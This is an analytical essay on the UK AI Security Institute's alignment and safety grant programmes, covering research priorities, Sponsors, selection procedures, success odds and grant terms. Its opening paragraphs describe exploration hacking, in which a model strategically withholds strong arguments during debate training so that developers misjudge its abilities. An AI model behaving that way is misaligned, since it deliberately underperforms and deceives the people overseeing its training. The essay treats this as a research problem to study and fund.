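Exploration hacking is an example of a gap in the sketch that can lead to a funded project. Debate training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward but can't strengthen an argument the model never tries. A sufficiently capable model might avoid certain strong arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. Its score would level off, and the company would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to debate as well as it could. The first of the four claims would then be false, and the other three would no longer show that the system was safe.

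Buhl and colleagues call the missing evidence an exploration guarantee, and they admit they don't know how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

AISI's May 2025 agenda turned this idea into an experiment for other researchers to try. It also raised the broader theoretical question of whether training, once it settles down, has reached the best strategy or got stuck on a worse one. Learning theory has a good answer for convex problems, which resemble a landscape with a single valley, where walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. But the landscape for a modern neural network has many valleys, so walking downhill can end in one that isn't the lowest.

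Both parts of the problem then became funding priorities for the Alignment Project. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covers models that strategically withhold abilities during training. AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford that fits the second priority. They study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training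 towards aligned solutions.

AISI doesn't connect this grant to the debate sketch, so the link is an inference from their subject matter. It is plausible because Buhl and colleagues had suggested that learning theory might provide evidence about training that gets stuck. But even if the Stanford project succeeds, it would fill only part of the gap. Researchers could know how likely training is to reach each solution without knowing which solutions are honest, and a better optimiser might not stop a model from deliberately avoiding certain arguments. The project is also useful without debate, because the Stanford researchers could apply the same method to other kinds of training.

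The grant to LawZero matches the published questions more closely. LawZero's Scientist AI uses one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, and AISI's list includes questions about this kind of arrangement, which AISI calls a prover-verifier game. Another question on the list is whether the results on debate carry over to a Bayesian approach, which works with probabilities throughout. AISI cites a 2025 paper by LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, and colleagues as the example. The overlap may just reflect Bengio's prominence in a small field, but it makes the grant a weak example of bringing in new people.

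### The Research Sponsor after an award

The Research Sponsor has no seat on the final assessment panel but continues to work with a project after it wins funding. AISI expects most grantees to have a monthly call with their Sponsor and to report on agreed financial and non-financial measures. The Sponsor may also arrange meetings, in person or online, to review progress and discuss findings, but AISI doesn't require visits to the grantee's laboratory.

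While revising the proposal, the Sponsor and the applicant agree on how often they will meet, based on how much help the project needs. Larger and longer projects require more reporting. At the end, the grantee submits a final report on the findings and on what the project produced, such as a paper, software or an experiment.

The UK AI Security Institute presents this mainly as a benefit, and promises grantees an expert who knows alignment and can discuss ideas throughout the project. This may help newcomers a good deal, because without one an economist can spend months on a model of AI behaviour that rests on an assumption any alignment researcher would have questioned in the first call. The Sponsor can also tell a grantee that another team has just solved part of the problem, which is the kind of coordination promised in the agenda.

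Sponsoring projects takes a lot of staff time. If all 60 projects had a monthly call, Sponsors would hold 720 calls a year, or about 14 a week, in addition to reading drafts. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but only some of them work on alignment. Sponsors may therefore have little time for projects that seem to be going well, and a fund several times larger would need more Sponsors or a less personal system.

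The Sponsor both advises and monitors the grantee, and these roles can conflict. An adviser needs to hear early that an experiment isn't working. But AISI may link payment to reports, which gives a grantee some reason to delay bad news until it has passed the next milestone. A separate grants officer could check the milestones, leaving the monthly call for discussing the science.

### What AISI does with the findings

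The AI Security Institute (AISI) told Challenge Fund applicants that their work "could be applied to real world model testing" and could support advice on AI policy and international governance. For example, a university group could develop a new test on a publicly available model, and AISI's staff could then run it on a model the public can't access. The Alignment Project's terms give AISI a free licence to use what grantees produce, so it wouldn't need further permission from them.

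Alignment research has to go through more steps before it makes AI systems safer. A proof about stability could fill one of the gaps in the debate sketch, but it wouldn't make any system safer until an AI company adopted debate as a training method. AISI doesn't build the most advanced models, so it could only try to persuade a company to do this.

The third use is advice to ministers. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving, by then preparing to leave as chief scientist, recalls commenting on the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments within days of arriving. He also writes that AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention inside the British government and in others. Both examples involve AISI's own staff. They are decent evidence that its scientists have the government's attention, but a grantee's result first has to reach one of those scientists and seem important enough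 to pass on. The Systemic AI Safety Grants offered a more direct route, since AISI promised in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) to connect grantees with people elsewhere in government and outside it.

### Whether grantees can use unreleased models

The published terms don't give grantees the early access to models that AISI's staff have. The Alignment Project offers them compute credits, but on the same web page AISI tells potential employees that they will have "priority access to top models". The Challenge Fund offers computing case by case and doesn't mention unreleased models either. A company could still arrange access with a grantee separately.

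AISI can also test models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. It did this with two OpenAI models in *Zero Energy*, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete the test, which AISI had spent five months building and securing. A grantee using compute credits would presumably get a model with its safeguards on, and might measure how well it refuses to help with an attack rather than how well it can carry one out.

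Much of the Alignment Project's research hardly depends on access to the latest models. A theorem about debate doesn't require it, and researchers can study exploration hacking in smaller models that they train to misbehave. When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, because of the access and scale available there. He now calls that "a bad take". He found far more scope for independent research than he had expected, though some work does go more smoothly inside a company, such as very large training runs or experiments that require access to the inner workings of the newest models.

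Outside researchers' disadvantage may still be growing. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Independent researchers would learn late what these models can do, and their experiments on public models could be out of date before they finished without the researchers knowing.

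AISI's own access isn't secure either. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Later that month, CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* carried a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

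The White House seems to have backed down within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that at least OpenAI has continued to cooperate. But AISI still depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

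The dispute did not directly affect grantees, who had no early access to lose. It could have hurt them indirectly, since AISI's staff would be the ones to try a grantee's test on an unreleased model. It also makes wider access seem less likely, because if the White House was uneasy about an allied government's laboratory, it would probably be more uneasy about researchers in dozens of countries. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that would affect even grantees who only wanted to buy ordinary access.

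The British government has another reason to fund theory outside AISI. If AISI lost access to American models for six months, much of its in-house testing would stop, but grants for mathematics would still be useful.

### Directed questions and open ones

A funder that publishes detailed questions gets answers that fit together, but it may also attract applicants who agree with it. The debate agenda is a fairly clear example of this risk. Irving was the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety method, and he co-wrote the sketch that shaped AISI's alignment agenda. Applicants who think debate is a dead end might reasonably wonder about their chances.

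The evidence for debate is also mixed. Buhl and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped judges answer more accurately when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Experiments with little or no such difference haven't shown the same benefit. If debate fails, some of the work on its details will lose most of its value.

AISI acknowledges in *Our priority research areas* that some subjects have more detailed questions largely because its staff and their collaborators have worked on them. An earlier version gives debate as the example. AISI asks applicants not to treat the level of detail as a ranking, but they may do so anyway, because it is easier to write a proposal in response to ten precise questions than to one vague paragraph, and easier for a reviewer to see that the proposal is relevant. The expert advisers could add to this effect. Two of the seven, Andrea Lincoln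 and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the project on the AISI website specifically for seeking provable guarantees, although the others include a psychologist and the head of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

This criticism has several good replies. AISI accepts proposals on questions it hasn't listed, and it refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for other ideas. It also welcomes non-technical work on governance and policy if it fits the project's priorities. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose subjects it thinks the AI safety community underrates, which would make the list a correction to the field's fashions. The awards also cover topics other than debate. For example, the Yale and MIT project on incentives and on what an AI system should remember or forget fits AISI's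 *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

Many of the listed questions would still be useful if debate failed. A reader who commented on the May 2025 agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought it led to broadly useful problems. In its reply, the team agreed that it was important for the problems to be useful regardless of debate. Exploration hacking, for example, could affect almost any method that trains a model by reward, and shared human biases are a problem wherever people judge an AI system's work. Questions about how much computing the estimator needs are much more specific to one protocol. AISI could reduce its risk by funding more of the broadly useful questions, or by marking which questions depend on debate so that applicants could choose.

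Open calls also encourage conformity, since applicants will propose whatever their field already respects. Irving thinks habit, shared preferences and some groupthink similarly keep safety research at AI companies within a narrow range. A government team with one favourite method could narrow its research in the same way. He also writes that no single approach to alignment is all that likely to work, which is a strong argument for keeping part of any fund open. Directed questions are easier to justify where a problem is precise and a solution would clearly help someone, as with the stability theorems.

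Three months after the Challenge Fund opened, when it had received more than a hundred applications, AISI revised the fund's priority areas to match its own research agenda more closely. AISI said this would show applicants more clearly what it wanted to support. The change probably saved some people from writing proposals that had no chance, but it also made the fund a little less likely to bring in ideas AISI didn't expect.

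### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI changed its name in February 2025, between its first and second calls for proposals, so comparing the two calls gives some evidence of whether the scope of its grants also changed.

| Call | Name at the time | Main concern | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Present and future harms to society, including those from the systems around a model | UK-based researchers in any field, from universities, businesses, civil society or government |
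| Challenge Fund, March 2025 | AI Security Institute | Cyber-attacks, misuse, manipulation of AI systems and failures in infrastructure | Researchers worldwide, from universities and non-profits |
| Alignment Project, July 2025 | AI Security Institute | AI systems that act in ways that threaten "our collective security" | Researchers worldwide, with companies eligible through some funders |

The clearest addition in 2025 was attackers: the Challenge Fund's description mentioned cyber-attacks and "bad actors" near the start. The 2024 call was for research on the wider systems in which people use AI, and it mentioned misuse only as something AISI had already been studying in the models themselves.

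It is harder to find anything that AISI removed. The Challenge Fund still covered infrastructure failures and still used "safety" alongside "security". AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, published under the new name, announced all 20 systemic grants with their original aim of making society more resilient. AISI's largest fund also came after the name change, and its subject, alignment, is at least as much about safety as about security in the usual sense.

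The emphasis narrowed, however. The phrase "present and future harms" to society is broad enough that it could probably have covered a study of unfair decisions by an AI hiring tool. That study would be harder to fit into the 2025 calls unless the applicant could connect it to the safe and secure development of AI. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* similarly introduces the dangers of AI as "serious security risks". The calls don't explicitly exclude unfairness, but an applicant studying it would have good reason to look for another funder.

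AISI's change of name may not explain all this, since the three programmes dealt with different subjects and AISI might have written much the same calls under its old name. The new name didn't make every security project eligible. When applicants to the Alignment Project asked about software security, hardware security and data privacy, AISI said that each was in scope only if it was linked to AI risks.

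## How applications are judged

AISI receives far more proposals than it can fund, however carefully it words a call. It has chosen between them differently in each of its three programmes. In the first, outside reviewers shortlisted proposals and AISI made the final choice. By the third, AISI staff did the shortlisting and a separate panel judged the remaining proposals.

### Outsiders sift and AISI chooses

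Two parts of UKRI ran the competition for the Systemic AI Safety Grants: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds university research, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. They organised the peer review, in which other experts read and score the proposals. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept the final decision, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, its list of answers to applicants' questions.

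The timetable was tight. The official competition notice, the AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024), lists an opening date of 15 October 2024 and a deadline of 26 November. Applicants needed only a rough budget at this stage. Reviewers from outside both AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) were to start scoring two days after the deadline and finish within about a week. UKRI sought volunteer reviewers through an open survey, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), and told them to expect about three hours of work.

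AISI reported that more than 150 reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. Shortlisted applicants had until 9 January to send a detailed budget and information about their partners. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the 82 proposals for merit and potential impact. AISI picked 20, its original target.

Three hours from each of 150 people comes to 450 hours, or about an hour and a half for each of 300 applications. If three people read each application, each reader had roughly half an hour for it. AISI gives the numbers of people and applications as minimums, so these are rough estimates. Half an hour is probably enough to spot a proposal that is off topic or badly thought out, but not to check whether an unfamiliar research method would work.

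AISI had promised to base its choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, which give it a good deal of freedom. If the panel's 20 favourites had all been about disinformation, AISI could have dropped some of them to make room for proposals about hospitals or power grids. A funder that wants a varied portfolio needs this discretion, because reviewers who score proposals one at a time can't see the overall mix. But AISI's announcement of the winners doesn't include the panel's ranking, so a rejected applicant from the shortlist can't tell from it whether the panel or AISI made the decision. ARIA is more direct about a similar arrangement. Its outside reviewers score proposals and give advice, but none of them can advance or reject an applicant, and a programme director weighs their views in recommending whom to fund.

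AISI originally called these "fast grants". It announced the programme in May 2024 but did not open applications for nearly five months. The winners were due to start work on 5 February 2025, 16 weeks after applications opened, which is quick for a competition with two rounds of review.

### Applying at any time

AISI ran the Challenge Fund itself and took applications on a rolling basis from 5 March 2025. Researchers first submitted a short expression of interest. AISI invited promising applicants to prepare a full application with a Research Sponsor, then decided whether to fund it.

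The government spoke of 12 weeks when it launched the fund, but the official listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and up to another 12 for the decision, with an unspecified period in between for work with the Sponsor. A researcher could therefore have waited more than five months for a decision on a £50,000 grant.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) changed its application process after potential applicants said it should be clearer and faster. By June, it was promising to shortlist within two to four weeks, expected the work with a Sponsor to take about two more, and aimed to decide within four weeks of the full application. The typical total was therefore ten weeks at most. AISI had cut its time limits by more than half within three months, so the original limits were probably more a cautious guess than a measure of how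 long it takes to read applications. It also published guidance on costs, because budgets had often caused confusion.

Rolling applications suit researchers, who don't have to wait a year because they missed a deadline by a week. They also spread out the work of reviewing. But AISI has to judge each proposal without knowing what will arrive later. If it funds a decent but unexciting proposal in the first month, it may have no money left for a better one in the sixth. If it rejects that proposal and nothing better comes, it has turned down useful work. A fixed standard helps if AISI sets it at about the right level, which is hard to do in a new field with a new fund.

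AISI reported over a hundred applications in the first three months, but its update doesn't include the number shortlisted or funded.

### One deadline and 800 applications

For the Alignment Project, AISI returned to a single deadline, 10 September 2025. It kept the Challenge Fund's two-stage process and Research Sponsors.

The UK AI Security Institute's first form allowed 500 words for the problem and how the applicant would solve it, 500 for what the project would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five earlier pieces of work by the team and linked to a profile of the lead researcher's career. By the deadline, the institute had received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

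AISI first checked that applicants were eligible. The Research Sponsors then judged the quality of the short forms, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline. If we assume that there were 20 Sponsors and that each of the 800 proposals had only one reader, each Sponsor would have had 40 to read in five working days. Sponsors could have started early on forms that came in during August, but it seems unlikely that most proposals had several careful readers if AISI kept to its plan.

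The 101 shortlisted applicants had three to four weeks to write a full application with their Sponsors, who could comment on the research method, the risks and the budget. A panel assessed the applications and made recommendations, and a selection board decided which to fund. Donors could also score applications by their own criteria. AISI planned to tell applicants between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. It announced the 60 winners publicly in February 2026, but they may have heard much earlier.

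### Five criteria, and no trading between them

AISI assessed Alignment Project proposals on five criteria:

1. Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem that fits the aims of the fund.
2. Feasibility: the team could carry out the plan with the time and money it asks for.
3. Innovation: the work is original and goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
4. Actionability: the project will produce something definite, and there is a plausible route by which other people will use it.
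5. Capacity: the team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

The same five criteria applied to the short form and the full application, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025). Applicants had to pass all five to win a grant. A proposal with a brilliant idea but an unrealistic timetable should therefore fail, even if its average score were high.

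This rule is stricter than it looks. If a typical proposal had a two-thirds chance of passing each of the five criteria, and the results were independent, only about 13% of proposals would pass them all. That happens to be close to the share AISI shortlisted, but the calculation is only an illustration. In practice the results are not independent, since a careful team tends to do well on several criteria at once, and AISI didn't publish a pass mark in its guidance.

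The rule makes most sense for feasibility and capacity, because a grant to a team that can't do the work is mostly wasted. It is harder to defend for the other criteria. Innovation conflicts with feasibility, since nobody can be sure that a really new method will work. Actionability could count against a theorist whose proof might be important in ten years but has no obvious user today. AISI seems to have been aware of this danger, since it told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. It went on to fund a fair amount of theory.

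It is unclear how strictly reviewers applied the rule that a proposal must pass every test. When an applicant asked which criterion was the most decisive at the first stage, AISI replied that it evaluated the forms "holistically" and that relevance, feasibility and practical impact gave a proposal the best chance. A holistic judgement lets a reviewer forgive one weakness because of other strengths, which the rule does not allow. AISI may have meant that reviewers judged the short forms as a whole and applied the full rule later, but it did not say so.

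### Why the Sponsor doesn't vote

AISI doesn't let the Research Sponsor who helped write a proposal sit on the panel that judges it, "to avoid advocacy bias". A Sponsor who had spent several weeks suggesting experiments and correcting the budget would be partly assessing their own work, and would probably want it to succeed. They might also argue for the proposal on grounds that no other panel member could check, such as how well the applicant took criticism. AISI also doesn't let Sponsors tell applicants the result.

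This rule is sensible, but it applies to the full application stage, where AISI rejected only 41 applicants. AISI had already rejected at least 699 on the basis of the short form, so about 94% of rejections came when the Research Sponsors were the reviewers and the independent panel had not yet seen anything.

Suppose a researcher proposes to show that debate, the method AISI's alignment team favours, can't work. A Sponsor from that team might reject the proposal in good faith because it seems naive to someone who has spent years on the subject, and the panel would never learn of it. A proposal to extend the team's own work would look relevant and feasible to the same Sponsor, receive expert help, and reach the panel in better shape. This bias can arise without anyone behaving improperly, because the people who wrote the research questions also decide which proposals go further.

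AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. That should deal with a Sponsor asked to read a friend's proposal, but probably not with one who shares an applicant's view of the field. AISI describes the panel as independent of "the Research Sponsors" in one document, but of the "assigned" ones in others. Under the second wording, a Sponsor could help one applicant and judge that applicant's rivals.

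The systemic competition reversed these roles. People from outside AISI sifted the proposals, so AISI's opinions couldn't keep one off the shortlist, but AISI made the final decision. Which arrangement is better depends on which mistake seems worse. Outside reviewers are less likely to screen out criticism of AISI, while AISI's specialists are more likely to recognise that someone else has already solved the problem. There is a reasonable case for letting specialists sift alignment proposals, because few outsiders know the literature. AISI could check their judgement with little extra work by sending a random 5% of the rejected forms, about 35, to the independent panel. If the panel wanted to know more about many of them, AISI would know that its first stage was too narrow.

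### The odds at each stage

The second-stage success rates are exact, but the first-stage and overall rates are upper limits because AISI gives the number of applications only as "over 300" and "800+".

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of reaching the shortlist | At most 27% | At most 13% |
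| Chance of a grant once shortlisted | 24% | 59% |
| Overall chance of a grant | At most 6.7% | At most 7.5% |

The overall odds of winning were similar, at best about one in 15 for the systemic grants and one in 13 for the Alignment Project. But shortlisted applicants had only a one in four chance of winning a systemic grant, compared with a better than even chance at the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's pattern is better for applicants, because most unsuccessful applicants found out before they had done the bulk of the work.

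Shortlisted applicants' success may have been partly luck. AISI drew up the Alignment Project's shortlist when the fund had about £15 million, enough for 33 projects at the eventual average of £450,000. With that budget, about 33% of shortlisted applicants would have received a grant. The additional £12 million that the coalition announced in February seems to explain much of the increase above that rate. AISI had declined to set a quota for the shortlist in advance, so it is unclear what success rate it expected.

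AISI gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, and only those on the shortlist had a Sponsor's comments, so most learned only that they had been rejected. This is understandable with 800 applications, but writing two or three sentences on each of the 699 rejected forms, at 15 minutes a form, would have taken only about 175 hours, or 23 working days. Feedback would have been especially useful to newcomers, who can't tell whether AISI disliked their idea or thought they had explained it badly. AISI invited people who had failed in its two earlier programmes to try the Alignment Project, and encouraged rejected applicants to revise their proposals for later rounds. Both suggestions would be more helpful if applicants had some idea of what to change.

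### What applying costs

Researchers spend time applying to a competition whether or not they win. A rough calculation of the time saved by a two-stage application assumes that a short form takes a team 3 working days and a full application takes 15 more. It also treats the number of applications as exactly 800.

Under those assumptions, applicants spent 2,400 working days on the short forms (800 × 3) and 1,515 on the full applications (101 × 15), for a total of 3,915. If AISI had asked all 800 applicants for both, the total would have been 14,400. A fund with only one stage would probably skip the short form, which would reduce the total to 12,000, about three times as much as the two-stage process.

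At an assumed £400 a day, the two-stage process cost applicants about £1.6 million, or 6% of the £27 million on offer. Requiring a full application from everyone would have cost them £5.8 million, or 21%. Unsuccessful applicants spent 2,835 of the 3,915 days that went into applying, time that many of them would otherwise have given to research, including research on AI safety. Some of that effort is still useful, since a team may reuse its proposal elsewhere or think more clearly for having written it.

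The assumed 15 days for a full application may be too low. Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and Graves (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 Australian health researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to the country's main medical research funder in 2012. Each proposal took an average of 34 working days, from which they estimated a total of 550 working years for all 3,727 proposals in that round. The figures depend on researchers' memories, and the Australian forms were much longer than AISI's. But the short first stage saves more time if the full application takes longer. If a full application to AISI also took 34 days, the two-stage process would have taken 5,834 days, compared with 27,200 if all 800 teams had written a full application straight away.

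Herbert and colleagues also found no sign that spending more time on a proposal improved its chances. Ten more days of work by the lead researcher were associated with a success rate 0.91 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.04, which is consistent with no effect. Weaker teams may need longer to write a proposal, so this doesn't prove that preparation is useless, but it suggests that a funder could ask for less of it without losing much.

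However, a short form gives reviewers only 1,200 words about the project, so they have to rely more on the applicants' names and past publications. AISI said it wanted researchers who had never worked on alignment, and those applicants most need space to explain themselves. The systemic competition was a compromise, in which applicants described the whole project at once but only the 82 on the shortlist had to produce a detailed budget.

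### How much depends on chance

All these procedures rely on experts to tell good proposals from bad ones. Research on other funders gives some reason to doubt how finely experts can do this.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied the scores that panel members gave to 2,705 proposals to the same Australian funder in 2009, 620 of which won funding. They repeatedly drew random samples from each panel's scores and worked out which proposals would have won each time, as if slightly different people had sat on the panel. They found that 255 proposals (9%) always won, 788 (29%) sometimes won, and 1,662 (61%) never won.

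59% of the 620 grants went to proposals that might have missed out with a different set of scores. The 255 certain winners left 365 grants for the 788 borderline proposals, which therefore had an average chance of about 46%, close to a coin toss. The study also found, reassuringly, that the panels' verdict on most proposals was stable, and most of those proposals were consistently rejected.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 cancer research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two scores for the same proposal were no more alike than two scores for different proposals. But all 25 had eventually won funding, some only after revision. The experiment therefore tested the harder task of ranking good proposals against each other, and provides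 little evidence about whether reviewers could recognise a bad one. The reviewers also gave their scores before any discussion, which might have brought them closer together.

Both studies suggest that reviewers are much better at weeding out weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. If that also holds for AI safety, chance had the most influence on the systemic competition at the end, when the panel and AISI chose 20 proposals from 82 that had already passed one review. The final choice was easier in the Alignment Project because there was money for most of the shortlist. Chance probably mattered most there in the first week, when AISI chose one proposal in eight based on a short form. A second team of reviewers would very likely have chosen a somewhat different list of 101.

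The Alignment Project's reviewers may have agreed with each other more or less than reviewers in medical research do. Cancer researchers share a set of methods, while the Alignment Project had to compare economists with complexity theorists in a field that has few agreed standards. On the other hand, AISI had published detailed questions, which may have given its reviewers a clearer idea of what to look for. AISI could find out by having two separate teams score the same 50 forms in its next competition. At half an hour per form, the second set of scores would take 25 hours.

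### Drawing lots and asking rivals

If reviewers can't tell which of the middling proposals are better, a funder could choose among them by lottery. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a three-year trial of this in 2022 with its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 each. Assessors decide only whether an application is good enough to fund. If more pass than the Academy can fund, it picks the winners at random.

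The Academy has reported that the grants now reach a wider range of researchers and universities. That is encouraging, but every eligible applicant in a round enters the same draw, so the evidence comes from comparing one period with another, and publicity about the trial may have attracted people who would not have applied before. The trial also can't yet show whether randomly chosen projects produce better or worse research than those a panel would have picked.

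The AI Safety Institute told applicants for the systemic grants that it "may use partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. Its later account of the selection doesn't mention randomisation, so the institute may not have needed it.

A lottery is especially attractive for AI safety because researchers disagree about which approaches to alignment are promising, and a panel that decides by consensus will tend to fund whatever most of its members already believe in. A draw among sound proposals gives unfashionable ideas the same chance as popular ones. It also saves the panel from spending a day on distinctions it can't reliably make. But reviewers' scores may contain useful information even when they are noisy, and a lottery discards it. That matters more for a grant of £1 million than for one of £10,000. A minister might also find it awkward to explain that the recipient of £1 million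 of public money was chosen at random, although, judging by the Australian figures, luck already seems to play a large, unacknowledged part in funding decisions.

A sensible compromise would be to fund the few proposals that every reviewer admires, reject those that fall short, and allocate the remaining grants by lottery among the rest. If a panel with 20 grants to award had 10 clear favourites and 30 proposals it couldn't separate, each of the 30 would have a one in three chance of a grant.

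UKRI has also tried to cope with large numbers of applications by making applicants review each other's. In guidelines for an AI call, UKRI (2026) argues that this shares the work among people who already know the call well and takes pressure off its regular reviewers. The government uses the same method to allocate time on its AI computers. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each applicant agrees to review up to five other applications within three to four weeks.

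Applicants who review one another's proposals may mark down their competitors. For a fellowship scheme on AI and the study of research itself, UKRI (2025) divided applicants into separate pools so that nobody reviewed a proposal competing with their own. Applicants from the same institution could not receive each other's proposals, and an algorithm prevented pairs or trios of applicants from reviewing one another. Independent moderators read the reviews, and an applicant who gave low scores without good reason could be disqualified.

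If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had reviewed five other proposals, the first stage would have produced 4,000 reviews, far more than AISI's staff could have done in a week. Every applicant could also have received comments. But at an hour per review, applicants would together have spent more than 500 extra working days, and UKRI itself accepts that the duty is hard on part-time and early-career researchers. Economists who were new to alignment would also have judged proofs about debate. The method seems better suited to a call in which most applicants work in the same field. If the research were on getting round a model's safeguards, rivals would also see each other's unpublished attacks.

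### How fast a funder can decide

Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research, showed that a funder can judge applications quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020. Applicants could fill in the form in under half an hour, and the fund aimed to reply within 48 hours. By the time Collison, Cowen and Hsu published *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the fund had made over 260 grants worth more than $50 million, an average of about $190,000. In their survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to speak well of a fund that paid them, but the figure is some evidence that the grants led to additional research.

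Several funders of AI research have adopted parts of this model. The AI company Thinking Machines asks applicants to its *Safety Research Grants* for a one-page summary and the researchers' CVs, and promises a review within a week of the deadline. Philanthropic funders can take longer. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a call for work on how smaller countries can help to make AI safe. The foundation expects the first form to take under an hour and a final decision to take up to eight weeks. The Alignment Project's planned eight to ten weeks and the Challenge Fund's revised timetable are close to that. On paper, AISI is about as fast as a private foundation, and much slower only than funders whose main purpose is speed.

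Fast Grants saved time partly by limiting applications to scientists at academic institutions who were already working on Covid-19, so reviewers could rely on the applicant's reputation and the university's checks. AISI would find this harder to copy because it wants newcomers, including some from small organisations that no university has vetted. Its staff need time to confirm that an organisation exists, is solvent and can account for the money. They also need to consider whether the research itself could do harm, and two days is a short time to decide whether a method of attacking AI systems is safe to develop. Such proposals are eligible because AISI accepts projects that investigate new threats as well as defences.

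Speed matters most for research on models that companies will soon replace. AISI also loses good applicants when it delays, because they may accept another offer or be unable to hire the researcher they wanted.

The Alignment Project put grants of £50,000 and £1 million through the same two stages, although a mistaken grant of £50,000 costs only a twentieth as much. AISI could offer a quick decision on the smallest grants and keep the panel for the large ones. If it made 20 grants of £50,000 after a two-week review, and the lighter scrutiny raised the failure rate from 20% to 30%, two more projects would fail. That would cost £100,000, less than a quarter of the average Alignment Project grant. The security check is the one step AISI shouldn't skip for small grants, because the harm a dangerous result could do depends little on the project's budget.

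## What the grant agreement requires

Once a proposal wins, the researcher's employer has two weeks to sign an agreement with the funder. DSIT published its standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants it paid for. Other coalition members may use agreements with different terms. Most of DSIT's terms protect public money, and they suit a university with a finance office and cash reserves much better than a charity with four staff.

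### Who can hold a grant

The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. PhD students can therefore work on a project, but they can lead one only if their university employs them. Independent researchers can apply, but AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the money. Collaborators can be freelance consultants. The host pays them and bears the risk if they don't deliver.

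Requiring an institution to hold the grant gives the government a body with accounts and insurance to pursue if something goes wrong. It also ties the grant to the lead researcher's employer. If the researcher moves to another university mid-project, AISI ends the agreement rather than transferring it. An independent researcher has to find, or be matched with, a host willing to accept liability for an outsider's project. ARIA (2024) has a separate grant agreement for individuals, so a public funder can manage without this rule.

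Only UK-based researchers could lead the systemic grants, and the AI Safety Institute allowed at most 30% of the money to go to international partners.

AISI uses background checks to exclude organisations that look financially unstable or pose a risk of fraud. This is a reasonable precaution, but a new organisation may look unstable mainly because it hasn't won any grants yet.

### What the grant pays for

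The funders cover all of a project's eligible costs. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists these as staff, materials and minor equipment, licences and computing, travel, and overheads, which are shared expenses such as rent and accounting. A host can claim no overheads, claim 20% of its labour costs, or calculate its own figure for AISI to review. The 20% option is quicker because it needs no further paperwork. On a £180,000 grant with £140,000 of labour costs, it would provide £28,000 for overheads and leave £12,000 for everything else. A university with expensive laboratories would probably recover more by calculating its own figure.

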